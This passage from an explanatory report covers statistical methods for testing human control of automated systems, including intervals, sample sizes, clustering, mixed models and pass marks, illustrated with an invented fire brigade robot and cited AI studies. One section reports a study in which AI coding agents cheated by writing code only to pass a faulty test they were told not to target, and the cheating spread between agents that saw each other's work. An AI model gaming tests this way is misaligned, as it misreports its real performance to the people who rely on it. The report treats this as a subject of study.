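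Many researchers use a simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on a normal approximation. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against using this interval for tests of language models with fewer than a few hundred data points. If an operator catches ten faults out of ten, for example, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. In their simulations with 100 data points, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

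The exact interval has the opposite fault of being wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer an approximation called the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results from 15 to 100 trials. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 trials. After ten hits out of ten, the lower limit is 69% with the exact method and 72% with Wilson's. The choice between them matters much less than having only ten events, but the wider, exact interval seems better for a claim about safety.

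### A series of hits without a miss

Suppose operators catch every fault in the test. If their true miss rate is m, the probability of no misses in n critical events is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with the result is the one at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 30 hits in a row, m is 9.5%. This is a one-sided 95% bound, which suits testers who only want to know how high the miss rate could be. To plan a test, they can solve the same equation for n:

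n = ln 0.05 / ln(required hit rate)

| Hit rate to support | Critical events needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Because ln 0.05 is about −3, the miss rate could be as high as roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The formula also applies to machines. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), of the security company APIsec, also arrives at 299 trials for ruling out a 1% rate of harmful answers from an AI model. Kaur adds that comparing two rates takes more trials. Favouring a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1% by ten to one takes 458 trials without a harmful answer. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software trained to control simulated robots, uses 90% confidence instead of 95%, so 45 runs without a failure are enough to support a failure rate below 5%.

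A test that allows more misses needs more events. To support a hit rate of 95%, testers need 59 events with no misses, 93 with at most one miss, or 124 with at most two. They should choose one of these tests beforehand, because extending the test after each miss would give a poor operator extra chances to pass.

The 59-event test also fails many good operators. An operator with a true hit rate of 99% would complete it without a miss only 55% of the time. The 93-event test takes longer, but it permits one miss, and the same operator would pass it 76% of the time.

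### Only critical events count

In all of these formulas, n is the number of critical events, not the number of trials. If one trial in 50 contains a critical event, collecting 59 of them takes about 2,950 trials, or roughly 740 hours if each trial lasts 15 minutes. The other trials are still useful for measuring how often operators intervene needlessly.

A manufacturer might truthfully advertise "no missed errors in 1,000 trials". If critical events occur about once in 50 trials, the claim rests on about 20 events, and the miss rate could be as high as 14%. Readers should look for the number of critical events and doubt the claim if the manufacturer does not give it.

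The number of critical events also varies by chance, so 2,950 trials will yield fewer than 59 about half the time. Testers can avoid a shortfall by continuing until they have 59. This doesn't bias the result, because the decision to stop depends only on how many critical events have occurred, not on whether the operators caught them.

Inserting faults keeps the number of trials manageable. With a fault in one of every four trials, as in the fire brigade's plan, 59 faults take 236 trials. But even if all 48 firefighters caught their first fault, the brigade could claim a hit rate of only 94% for unexpected faults. Claiming 95% would take 59 firefighters, and claiming 99% would take 299.

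### Comparing two designs

Suppose the brigade wants to compare two versions of the operator's screen. A false positive is finding a significant difference between screens that are equally good. A false negative is failing to detect a real difference. Testers usually limit false positives to 5% by calling a difference significant only if equally good screens would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. The usual target is 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of missing a difference of that size.

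If the true hit rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of critical events needed for each screen is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the two-sided 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. For hit rates of 70% and 85%,

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1275) / 0.0225 ≈ 118

so the comparison takes about 236 critical events in all. Smaller differences take many more:

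| Hit rates | Critical events per screen |
|---|---|
| 70% and 90% | 59 |
| 70% and 85% | 118 |
| 70% and 80% | about 290 |
| 70% and 75% | about 1,250 |

If the brigade split its 48 operators between the two screens, it would have 24 first faults for each, and the power to detect a difference between 70% and 85% would be only about 24%. The observed difference would have to be at least about 23 points to be significant, so any significant result would exaggerate the true difference of 15 points.

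Testers can often use fewer trials if they run both designs on the same tasks. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of AI agents that hand work to one another, planned 144 pairs of runs for one hypothesis. That was enough to detect differences of about 12 points at 80% power, even with a significance level stricter than 5%. The brigade could use pairs for later faults but not for first faults, because each person can meet a first fault only once.

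Studies of AI systems often have too little statistical power. *CogArena* (2026) puts AI agents through psychology experiments to see whether they show the same patterns as people. In moral dilemmas, for example, people show a preference for legality in 68% of choices. Detecting a preference of that size takes about 50 trials, but the first version of the test has six. An exact two-sided test at the 5% level would detect a preference only if all six choices agreed, which would happen about 10% of the time for an agent with the human preference. The researchers therefore treat a negative result on such a short test as weak evidence.

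Large tests can also leave small differences in doubt. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran AI coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems. An agent's highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the agent and its settings. A reported gain of two or three points from a single run may therefore be due to chance alone.

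### When no difference appears

Suppose operators catch 40 of 50 faults with the old screen and 38 of 50 with the new one. The difference of four percentage points is far from statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the new screen gives operators the same control. The 95% interval for the old screen's advantage runs from −12 to 20 percentage points, so 50 faults per screen are too few to rule out that the new screen is considerably worse.

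Testers who want to claim equal control need an equivalence test. Before the trials, they choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. Afterwards, they calculate a 90% interval for the difference and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction. With a margin of 10 points, the two screens fail the test.

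Often a difference matters in only one direction. If the new screen is cheaper or less tiring, the brigade may only need to know that it is not much worse than the old one. A non-inferiority test checks this by comparing only the unfavourable end of the interval with the margin.

If both screens really have a hit rate of 80%, the tests need these numbers of critical events per screen for 80% power:

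| Margin | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 198 | 275 |
| 5 points | about 790 | about 1,100 |

The choice of margin is a moral and practical judgement. Setting a margin of 10 points means accepting that operators may miss one more sensitive decision in every ten. Losses within the margin can also add up. If each new screen is ten points worse than the one before, three updates lower the hit rate from 80% to 50%. Comparing every new version with the original would be safer.

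### Stopping early, rerunning and measuring everything

The calculations so far assume that testers decide in advance how many critical events to collect and then analyse them once. Checking the results along the way and stopping when they look good makes a false positive more likely. If two screens are equally good, the chance of finding a significant difference at some point rises from 5% with one check to about 14% with five evenly spaced checks and about 19% with ten. Testers who kept collecting events and checking forever would eventually find a significant difference.

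Rerunning a test until someone passes has a similar effect. Suppose operators pass if they catch ten faults out of ten. An operator with a true hit rate of 80% has an 11% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 43% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A report that mentioned only the successful attempt would be misleading.

Allowing a system several attempts can make it look more capable. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, one coding agent solved 34% of the problems on an average attempt, 53% if one success in five attempts was enough, and 16% if all five had to succeed. The 53% may be relevant to a programmer who can test five solutions and keep the best, but an operator who has to stop a robot from sending a crew into a collapsing building has only one attempt.

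Some reruns are legitimate, such as those after a simulator crash. But testers should define the permitted reasons beforehand, or they may start to find technical faults mainly in the runs that went badly. *Signed but Not Safe* permits at most three attempts, and allows a repeat only after a failure of speed.

Measuring many things creates the same problem within a single experiment. If testers compare two equally good screens on 20 independent measures, there is a 64% chance that at least one difference will be significant at the 5% level.

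The simplest remedy is to name one main measure in advance and treat the others as exploratory. If several are equally important, testers can apply Holm's correction to their p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the designs were equally good. With three measures, the testers compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. If the values are 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040, the first is significant because it is below 0.0167. The second is above 0.025, so neither it nor the third is significant, although both are below 0.05.

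Measures from the same trials tend to rise and fall together, which makes simple corrections for multiple comparisons stricter than necessary. Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf procedure, which accounts for this, but only with 30 or more trials.

### Writing the plan down first

Pre-registration means putting a dated plan on record before collecting the data. For a test of control, the plan should state the main measure and its scoring rule, the number of critical events, any margin, the grounds for excluding or repeating a trial, and when the testers will stop running trials. They can still explore the data afterwards, and readers can tell which findings were planned.

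The plan in *Signed but Not Safe* is a good example. It gives the power for each hypothesis and labels one as weakly powered. It uses Holm's correction and rules out adding samples after the researchers see the results. The researchers would drop one hypothesis from the main analysis if it had fewer than 60 usable pairs. They expected it to fall short, but it reached 61 and so stayed in.

A plan should also specify which situations the result is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider interval because the test questions are a sample of that population. Similarly, a fire brigade has to decide whether it wants the hit rate for the 48 buildings in its simulation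 or for buildings in general.

Official guidance on these matters is still quite general. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators of language models to define what they are measuring in advance, document every change to the procedure, and balance statistical power against cost. It sets no minimum number of trials. It also doesn't cover tests of AI agents or studies of people working with AI, so anyone testing human control has to adapt its advice.

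### Wald's sequential test

The sequential probability ratio test is designed for testers who want to check the results after every event. Abraham Wald developed it during the Second World War for quality control in manufacturing. The test uses the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule and sets the stopping points in advance.

Suppose the brigade would accept a screen with a hit rate of 85% and reject one with a hit rate of 70%. The testers start with a ratio of 1 and update it after each critical event:

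- after a hit, they multiply it by 0.85 / 0.70 ≈ 1.21
- after a miss, they multiply it by 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5

The stopping points depend on the errors the brigade will tolerate. Let α be the probability of accepting a 70% screen and β the probability of rejecting an 85% screen. With α = 5% and β = 20%, the testers

- accept the screen when the ratio reaches (1 − β) / α = 0.80 / 0.05 = 16
- reject it when the ratio falls to β / (1 − α) = 0.20 / 0.95 ≈ 0.21
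- continue as long as the ratio is between the two

In this invented run, the operators miss the seventh fault and catch all the others:

| Critical events | Hits | Misses | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 3.2 | continue |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 1.6 | continue |
| 18 | 17 | 1 | 13.6 | continue |
| 19 | 18 | 1 | 16.5 | accept |

Without the miss, the test would have ended after 15 hits. If the first three trials had all been misses, it would have ended there in rejection.

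By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 31 critical events on average if the true hit rate is 85% and about 19 if it is 70%. A fixed-length test with the same error rates takes about 50. Needing fewer events is especially useful for first faults, because the brigade must recruit another firefighter for each one.

The method has some drawbacks. Testers have to score each event before starting the next. A single test can run much longer than the average, so they need a maximum length and a rule for what happens when they reach it. When the screen passes, the final hit rate also tends to be too high, because the testers stopped at a high point. In the example it is 18 out of 19, or 95%, but the test was only meant to separate 85% from 70%. If scoring takes time, the testers can instead plan a few checks at a stricter significance level. With five equally spaced checks, a level of about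 1.6% at each keeps the overall false positive rate near 5%.

### Harms too rare to test for

Some failures are so rare that no feasible number of trials is enough. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, showed this for automated cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to support three claims, and how long this would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

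| Claim about deaths | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion | 500 years |

The first figure comes from the zero-failure rule, with each mile as a trial. The last two assume that some people die in the test. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, showing the difference would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as known and fixed, though it is uncertain and changing, so they considered even these figures optimistic. They also noted that society might accept cars that were at most slightly worse than human drivers, and that a non-inferiority test could then take fewer miles.

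They concluded that developers could not establish the safety of automated cars by test driving before releasing them. Testing for more common events would take fewer miles. For example, developers could show that the rate of reported injuries was no higher than the human rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury.

Ten years later, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered more than 270 million miles by the end of June 2026. At the 2013 death rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. Even without a single death, Waymo's mileage would only come close to Kalra and Paddock's lowest figure, and the company was already serving the public while it drove these miles.

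The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger. By Waymo's own count, its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about three such crashes instead of 58. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of crashes in general. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Large differences in fairly common events are easy to detect. But as Quartz (2026) points out, the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

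Tests of AI models have the same limit. Kaur considers a type of harm that occurs less than about 1.4 times per 100,000 prompts, and a test with a budget of 100,000 prompts. Even if none of them led to harm, the result would favour half that harm rate over the full rate by less than two to one. Kaur proposes using more revealing tests. If a method of attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a harmful answer.

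Inserted faults give testers of human control a similar advantage, because they can measure the hit rate separately from how often the machine errs:

rate of uncaught errors = machine's error rate × (1 − hit rate)

Suppose a robot wrongly keeps one decision in 1,000. If operators catch 59 inserted faults out of 59, their miss rate is probably no higher than 5%, so at most about one decision in 20,000 would be an uncaught error. Supporting the same figure by observation alone would take about 60,000 decisions without an uncaught error. The shortcut requires knowing the robot's error rate. It also assumes that operators catch real faults as often as inserted ones, which is doubtful if real faults are much rarer.

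## How should the results be combined?

The sample sizes for independent trials are correct only if the critical events are independent, and in most experiments they are not, because trials share operators, scenarios and software. An operator who misses one fault is more likely than average to miss the next, so a second miss by the same person adds less information than a miss by a different operator.

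### Several trials per operator

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one operator's results are. It is the share of all variation that comes from stable differences between operators:

ρ = variance between operators / (variance between operators + variance within operators)

At 0, one operator's results are no more alike than results from different people. At 1, each operator catches either every fault or none. *Steering through Time* (2026), a study of how people interact with automated vehicles, uses the same formula for repeated measurements of participants' stress, mood and sleep.

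*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a guide to experiments on whole classes of students, explains how to correct for this correlation. With m trials per operator,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

and the effective number of trials is the number actually run divided by the design effect. Suppose 20 operators each complete 16 trials with one critical event per trial, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4, so the 320 trials carry as much information as 80 independent ones. If the operators catch 80% of the faults, the approximate 95% interval is 71% to 89%. Someone who treated all 320 trials as independent would report 76% to 84%.

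Giving the same people more trials soon stops helping. If the 20 operators completed 100 trials each, their 2,000 trials would be equivalent to only 96 independent ones, and more trials could never raise that figure above 20 / 0.2 = 100. Splitting the original 320 trials among 80 operators would give 200 effective trials. If operators complete different numbers of trials, m can be the average, or the largest for a more cautious estimate.

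The education guide reports that most correlations fall between 0 and 0.20, but the range is very wide. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison. In that study, 204 students supervised simulated air traffic, and each faced six conflicts between aircraft that the automation had failed to resolve. Differences between people accounted for about 37% of the variation in whether they resolved these conflicts, and 15% of the variation in how quickly. At a correlation of 0.37, the 320 trials would provide only as much information as 49 independent trials.

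Some measures vary even more from person to person. In a driving-simulator experiment, *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) found correlations of 0.56 to 0.62 for measures such as the gap that drivers left to the vehicle in front. These measures partly reflect driving style, so their correlations may be higher than the correlation for hits and misses. The drivers also differed much more in their usual gap than in how they reacted to a larger share of automated trucks on the road. This suggests that if each operator tries both of two screens, stable differences between operators largely cancel out. The design effect above would then make the comparison look less precise than it is. The formula suits an average hit rate, or a comparison in which different operators use each screen.

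Testers can make these corrections only if they know which trials belong together. *Fitness-Related Short Video Engagement and Body Appreciation*, a survey of 536 people in 12 groups, did not record which group each person belonged to. The researchers could only estimate that their sample was equivalent to between 100 and 373 independent people, for within-group correlations from 0.10 down to 0.01. A test of control should record the operator, scenario, date and software version for every trial.

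### Mixed models

A single design effect covers only one kind of grouping, but two trials may share an operator, a building or both. A mixed model, also known as a hierarchical or multilevel model, can handle these together. It estimates a typical hit rate and then an adjustment for each operator and each scenario:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β + u + v

Here p is the probability that a given operator catches the fault in a given scenario. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of catching it, which keeps p between 0 and 1. β sets the typical level, u is the operator's adjustment and v is the scenario's. Both adjustments average zero, and the model estimates how widely each varies. Testers can add further terms, such as the type of screen or whether the fault is the operator's first.

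If β is 1.39, a typical operator catches 80% of faults in a typical scenario. An operator with an adjustment of +0.9 catches 91%, and one with −0.9 catches 62%. In a hard scenario with an adjustment of −1, the weaker operator catches only 37%.

The model also adjusts for small samples. If an operator catches four faults out of four, the model estimates a catch rate below 100% because it pulls the estimate towards the average. This pull is stronger when the operator has completed fewer trials.

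A brigade can use the same model to predict how a newly assigned operator will perform. If the operators' adjustments have a standard deviation of 0.9, about 95% of operators have hit rates between 41% and 96% in a typical scenario. The interval for the average operator could be much narrower, but it doesn't show how far a new operator might differ from the average. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues took this approach in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020), which studied drivers whose automated steering failed without warning. They separated variation between drivers from each driver's own variation, then predicted responses for drivers they had not tested. Their model predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

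Groupings other than operator and scenario can matter too. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes a test of a drone's radar, which had to locate ships to within 250 metres. The plan was to collect six days of data over a month. Weather and sea conditions make results from the same day alike, so the model includes an adjustment for each day. Trials of a firefighting robot on the same day may also have similar results because they share an instructor or a badly adjusted display.

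Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how much the grouping by scenario can matter. They simulated an AI agent that attempted 20 tasks 20 times each and succeeded in 48% of attempts. The standard error was 7.3 percentage points when they grouped the attempts by task, but 2.5 points when they treated all 400 attempts as independent. More attempts at the same 20 tasks would keep shrinking the second figure, even though the agent would have faced no new tasks.

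The larger standard error applies to tasks in general. For those 20 tasks alone, it would be about 2.0 points, because the only remaining uncertainty is the chance variation in the agent's attempts. NIST's *New Report*, the American standards agency's summary of Keller and colleagues' work, recommends mixed models because they often give more precise estimates, though they require more assumptions. Britain's AI Security Institute also recommends multilevel models for tests of AI systems, and warns that ignoring the grouping can make a system look more or less capable than it is.

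No model can estimate variation that the experiment did not include. If every trial uses the same version of the robot's software, the results contain no information about other versions. A bug in that version that delays messages, for example, could lower the hit rate in every trial.

### Agents that copy one another

AI agents may depend on each other more directly, by reading each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code merely to pass that test, and 7% of agents working alone cheated by doing so. In teams, agents could see their teammates' submissions and whether each had passed an automatic check. Of those who saw a cheat that had passed, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest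 work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

If 30% of the 256 agents in one such network cheated, the 256 results would not be independent, because a single early cheat might have caused most of the other cheating. It is safer to count each network as one unit. Vaid built 12 networks.

Contact between agents also changes the rate itself, and widening the interval cannot correct for that. Testers who ran agents one at a time would have measured a cheating rate of about 7% no matter how many they ran, and would have badly misjudged the rate for teams. Vaid therefore recommends that tests let agents see one another's graded work.

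Human operators influence each other as well. If one firefighter mentions the inserted faults over lunch, her colleagues will be expecting their first one.

### Easy and hard events

Suppose operators catch 78 of 80 faults in easy scenarios and 10 of 20 in hard ones. The pooled hit rate is 88%, but the rate is 97.5% in easy scenarios and only 50% in hard ones. The pooled rate also depends partly on the testers' choice to include four times as many easy faults as hard ones.

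To estimate the hit rate in real use, testers can weight each group by how often it occurs there:

expected hit rate = (share of easy events × easy hit rate) + (share of hard events × hard hit rate)

If half of real events are hard, reweighting gives 0.5 × 97.5% + 0.5 × 50%, or about 74%. If only 5% are hard, it gives 95%. The share of hard events might come from a brigade's records. If it is uncertain, testers can report the result for several plausible mixtures. Reweighting also shows how little evidence there is about hard events. The approximate 95% interval for the 74% runs from 63% to 85%, mostly because the trials included only 20 hard events.

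Pooling can even reverse a comparison. Suppose the brigade tries a new screen, and this time most of the events are hard:

| | Easy events | Hard events | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old screen | 78 of 80 (97.5%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 88% |
| New screen | 20 of 20 (100%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 68% |

The new screen did better in both groups but looks 20 points worse overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. When easy and hard events are weighted equally, the new screen leads 80% to 74%.

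A system's average can also improve even when it gets worse on some tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared an AI model before and after extra training on simulated business tasks. In banking support, its average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but its rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of these falls are probably noise, since only 46 of the 97 rises and falls were statistically significant, but a bank would still want to know which tasks had lower success rates.

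### Worst groups and serious harm

Reporting the worst group as well as the average reveals such weaknesses. However, the lowest of several estimates tends to be too low. In the fire brigade's plan, each of the eight scenario types has 24 inserted faults. If the true hit rate were 80% in every type, the lowest of the eight observed rates would be about 68% on average. Testers should therefore run new trials of the worst type before concluding that it is harder than the rest.

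Neither the average nor the worst group takes account of how much harm a miss causes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give an AI agent's violations of its constraints a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and calculate

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

The same formula works for operators' misses. An operator who misses ten faults out of 100, all minor, scores 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975. Another who misses four out of 100, all serious, scores 1 − 0.04 × 1 = 0.96. The second operator catches more faults but scores lower because the missed faults are more serious.

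These weights are moral judgements. On this scale, four minor errors are as bad as one of the worst kind, so anyone who thinks a firefighter's death is worse than four brief delays needs a steeper scale. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Their safety score has the same problem, since that agent would get 0.99. Evaluators should therefore report the number of serious misses separately, whatever the weighted score.

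### Success every time

For some uses, even one miss is too many. If an operator catches each fault independently with probability 0.9, the chance of catching eight in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. AI researchers use pass^k to mean the probability that all k attempts succeed.

The answer changes if operators differ. Suppose half of them catch every fault and the other half catch 80%. The average hit rate is still 90%, but the chance that an operator catches all eight is

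(1.0⁸ + 0.8⁸) / 2 ≈ 58%

The average is higher because the better operators never fail, while the weaker ones have only a 17% chance of handling all eight events without a failure. This assumes that the same operator handles all eight. If the brigade picked an operator at random for each event, the chance would be 43% again.

Testers should therefore calculate the chance for each operator first and then average, as Milletarì and Kundu advise for an AI agent's tasks. They also warn against raising an observed success rate to a power, which gives too high an estimate on average. A better estimate is the share of all possible sets of k events from the operator's record that contain no miss. For an operator who catches nine faults out of ten, there are 45 possible sets of eight, and nine of them contain no miss. The estimate is therefore 20%, whereas 0.9⁸ would give 43%. With only ten events,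 both figures are very uncertain.

Several recent studies of AI agents use repeated runs in this way. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), about agents that operate ordinary computer programs, defines reliability as success in every repetition, and sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves. An agent with a 50% success rate might solve half of its tasks every time, or every task half of the time. The first kind of agent is much easier to supervise, because people can learn which tasks to keep for themselves. NIST gives a similar example from two sets of questions on which a group of AI models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did better on some questions than others. On logic problems, they varied less between questions but were less consistent on each one.

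Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 AI models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two tests. The newer models were much more accurate, but their overall reliability had improved only a little. One part of that reliability score is consistency, which for a task with success rate p is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent's consistency score is 1 if it always succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 80%, the score is only 0.36. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. But an agent that always fails also scores 1, so consistency is useful only alongside the success rate.

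Training may make a model more consistent without adding new abilities. After extra training, Milletarì and Kundu's model succeeded more often on a single attempt, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do some of the time.

### Should there be a pass mark?

The five experts in Verhagen and colleagues' focus group opposed setting a pass mark for the cascade method's final score. They thought designers should aim for the highest possible score instead of a minimum, and that the scores were too subjective for an accurate cut-off. One said the method should inform decisions, and that "a threshold is a way of automating the decision".

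Buyers and regulators still have to decide yes or no. If a brigade buys or rejects a robot without setting a pass mark, nobody can check whether it treated two manufacturers alike. Older safety-critical industries set numerical targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before they deploy an AI agent beyond a pilot project.

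In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a way to combine results for AI agents at banks. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. Their draft keeps the measures separate, and testers set minimum results, or "floors", before the runs begin. An agent that fails a safety floor gets no profile, however good its average.

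The proposal also tests whether human approval is real. If a bank says that a person approves every important action, but its records show staff approving everything by reflex, the profile classes the agent as more autonomous than the bank claims. The evidence includes how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject the agent's proposed actions, and how often they catch faults inserted by testers, who block the faults before they can do damage.

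The experts and Hsu and colleagues disagree less than they seem to. The experts were discussing a score that assessors assign by judgement on a six-point scale, whereas a minimum hit rate applies to counts of what operators did. A pass mark also need not imply that control is all or nothing, just as the law sets a limit for drivers even though drunkenness is a matter of degree. The experts' worry is still a good reason to publish the full results along with the verdict, because a manufacturer that only has to pass may stop improving once it does. Rabanser and colleagues add that developers can optimise for a reliability score without fixing the underlying faults.

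### A report with a verdict

The fire brigade could meet both needs by reporting each measure separately and applying a decision rule it wrote before the trials. In this invented example, the brigade approves the robot only if the lower end of every interval is above the floor. It rejects the robot if the upper end of any interval is below the floor. Otherwise, it runs more trials, up to a limit set in advance.

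| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Floor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, first faults | 26 of 48 (54%) | 39% to 69% | 50% | undecided |
| Hit rate, later faults | 115 of 144 (80%) | 72% to 88% | 70% | pass |
| Hit rate, later faults, lost contact (worst condition) | 23 of 36 (64%) | 46% to 79% | 50% | undecided |
| Robot's responsiveness to instructions | 44 of 48 buildings (92 points) | 80 to 98 points | 75 points | pass |

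The interval for all later faults accounts for each operator having met three of them. With a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same operator, the 144 faults provide about as much information as 103 independent ones. The other rows need no such correction, because each operator contributes at most one fault to the first and third rows, and the last involves no operators. The floor of 50% applies to all four conditions, so that the testers cannot choose a convenient one afterwards.

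On these results, the brigade would have to recruit more firefighters. Pooling the trials would have given a hit rate of 141 out of 192, or 73%, which might have looked good enough to approve. The complete report would also give the rate of needless interventions and list every serious miss with its cause. Readers who reject the idea of a pass mark could ignore the last two columns and still have all the evidence.

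A rule with several floors is hard to meet. If a good robot has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has only a 41% chance of passing all four. The brigade can run more trials to raise these chances, or set floors only for the essential measures.

The verdict should also state which robot, operators and conditions it covers. Hsu and colleagues' profiles expire after a set period and list the changes that void them earlier, such as a new AI model or wider permissions. For the firefighting robot, that list should include a new threshold for handing over decisions, since it changes which errors the operator has to catch.

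## What have experiments with repeated trials found?

The fire brigade's trials are invented, but researchers have run experiments on meaningful human control in simulations of a hospital, a burning building and a car. All three measured both what people did and how much control they felt they had, and the two often did not match.

### Sharing hospital beds with an AI agent

Van den Bosch and colleagues ran their triage experiment in February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would run out of beds for Covid patients. Each of the 21 participants sorted four series of 16 patients. With three intensive-care beds and six ward beds, many patients had to go home. The four conditions differed in how much the participant left to the software:

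- *alone*: the participant decided about every patient without help
- *advice*: an agent showed statistics and recommended a treatment, and the participant decided
- *shared*: the participant assigned some patients to the agent, which passed close calls back
- *autonomous*: the agent decided about every patient, using the guidelines and the participant's stated values

Overall, 54% of decisions complied with the guidelines. Compliance was highest in the shared condition, followed by the advice condition, the autonomous agent condition, and the condition where participants worked alone. All differences between pairs of conditions were significant except the one between the last two. More patients also survived in the shared and advice conditions, according to the simulation's model of their health.

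These results are hard to read as differences in human control. When participants worked alone, without a machine, they made every decision themselves, yet their compliance was lowest. The compliance score seems to have depended mostly on how much useful help people had. Practice may also have raised the later scores, since everyone worked alone first.

Each condition also had its own series of patients. The researchers built the four series to be similar, but if one contained easier cases, the result would look like an effect of the team design. They could have prevented this by rotating the series among the conditions.

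The autonomous agent's low compliance may be due more to its rules than to the lack of a human. The agent gave each patient 1 to 3 points for the severity of their symptoms, then added or subtracted up to one point for fitness, age, profession, gender and marital status. Patients with at least 3 points went to intensive care, those with at least 2 went to a ward, and the rest went home. A severely ill patient whose other characteristics added up to slightly less than zero would therefore miss intensive care even if a bed was free.

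Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that prior control over agents contributes little to meaningful human control. But their experiment tested only a weak form of prior control, because participants could not try out the agent's instructions and revise them, as a commander or hospital manager might.

The amount of control participants felt did not differ significantly between the conditions (p ≈ 0.10, with 19 people in the analysis). Their satisfaction when the experimenters showed them four of their decisions again did not differ significantly either (p ≈ 0.29). With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

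The measure of moral control showed no differences either, but results from the autonomous condition suggest that the measure was flawed. In that condition, the agent used a formula to apply the participant's stated values to every patient, so the score should have been clearly positive, but it averaged −0.14. The shortage of beds may be one reason, because a favoured patient who is sent home counts as −1, and with nine beds for 16 patients this was often unavoidable.

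Van den Bosch and colleagues write in their abstract that participants who received advice or shared the work "were able to exercise more control". The design did give these participants decisions that the autonomous agent would otherwise have made, but the questionnaire on felt control does not support the claim. The researchers also conclude that their measures of subjective control were sensitive enough to detect differences between the teams, but the significant differences came from other questions. With the autonomous agent, participants liked the task less, found the agent less believable and felt less of a moral burden.

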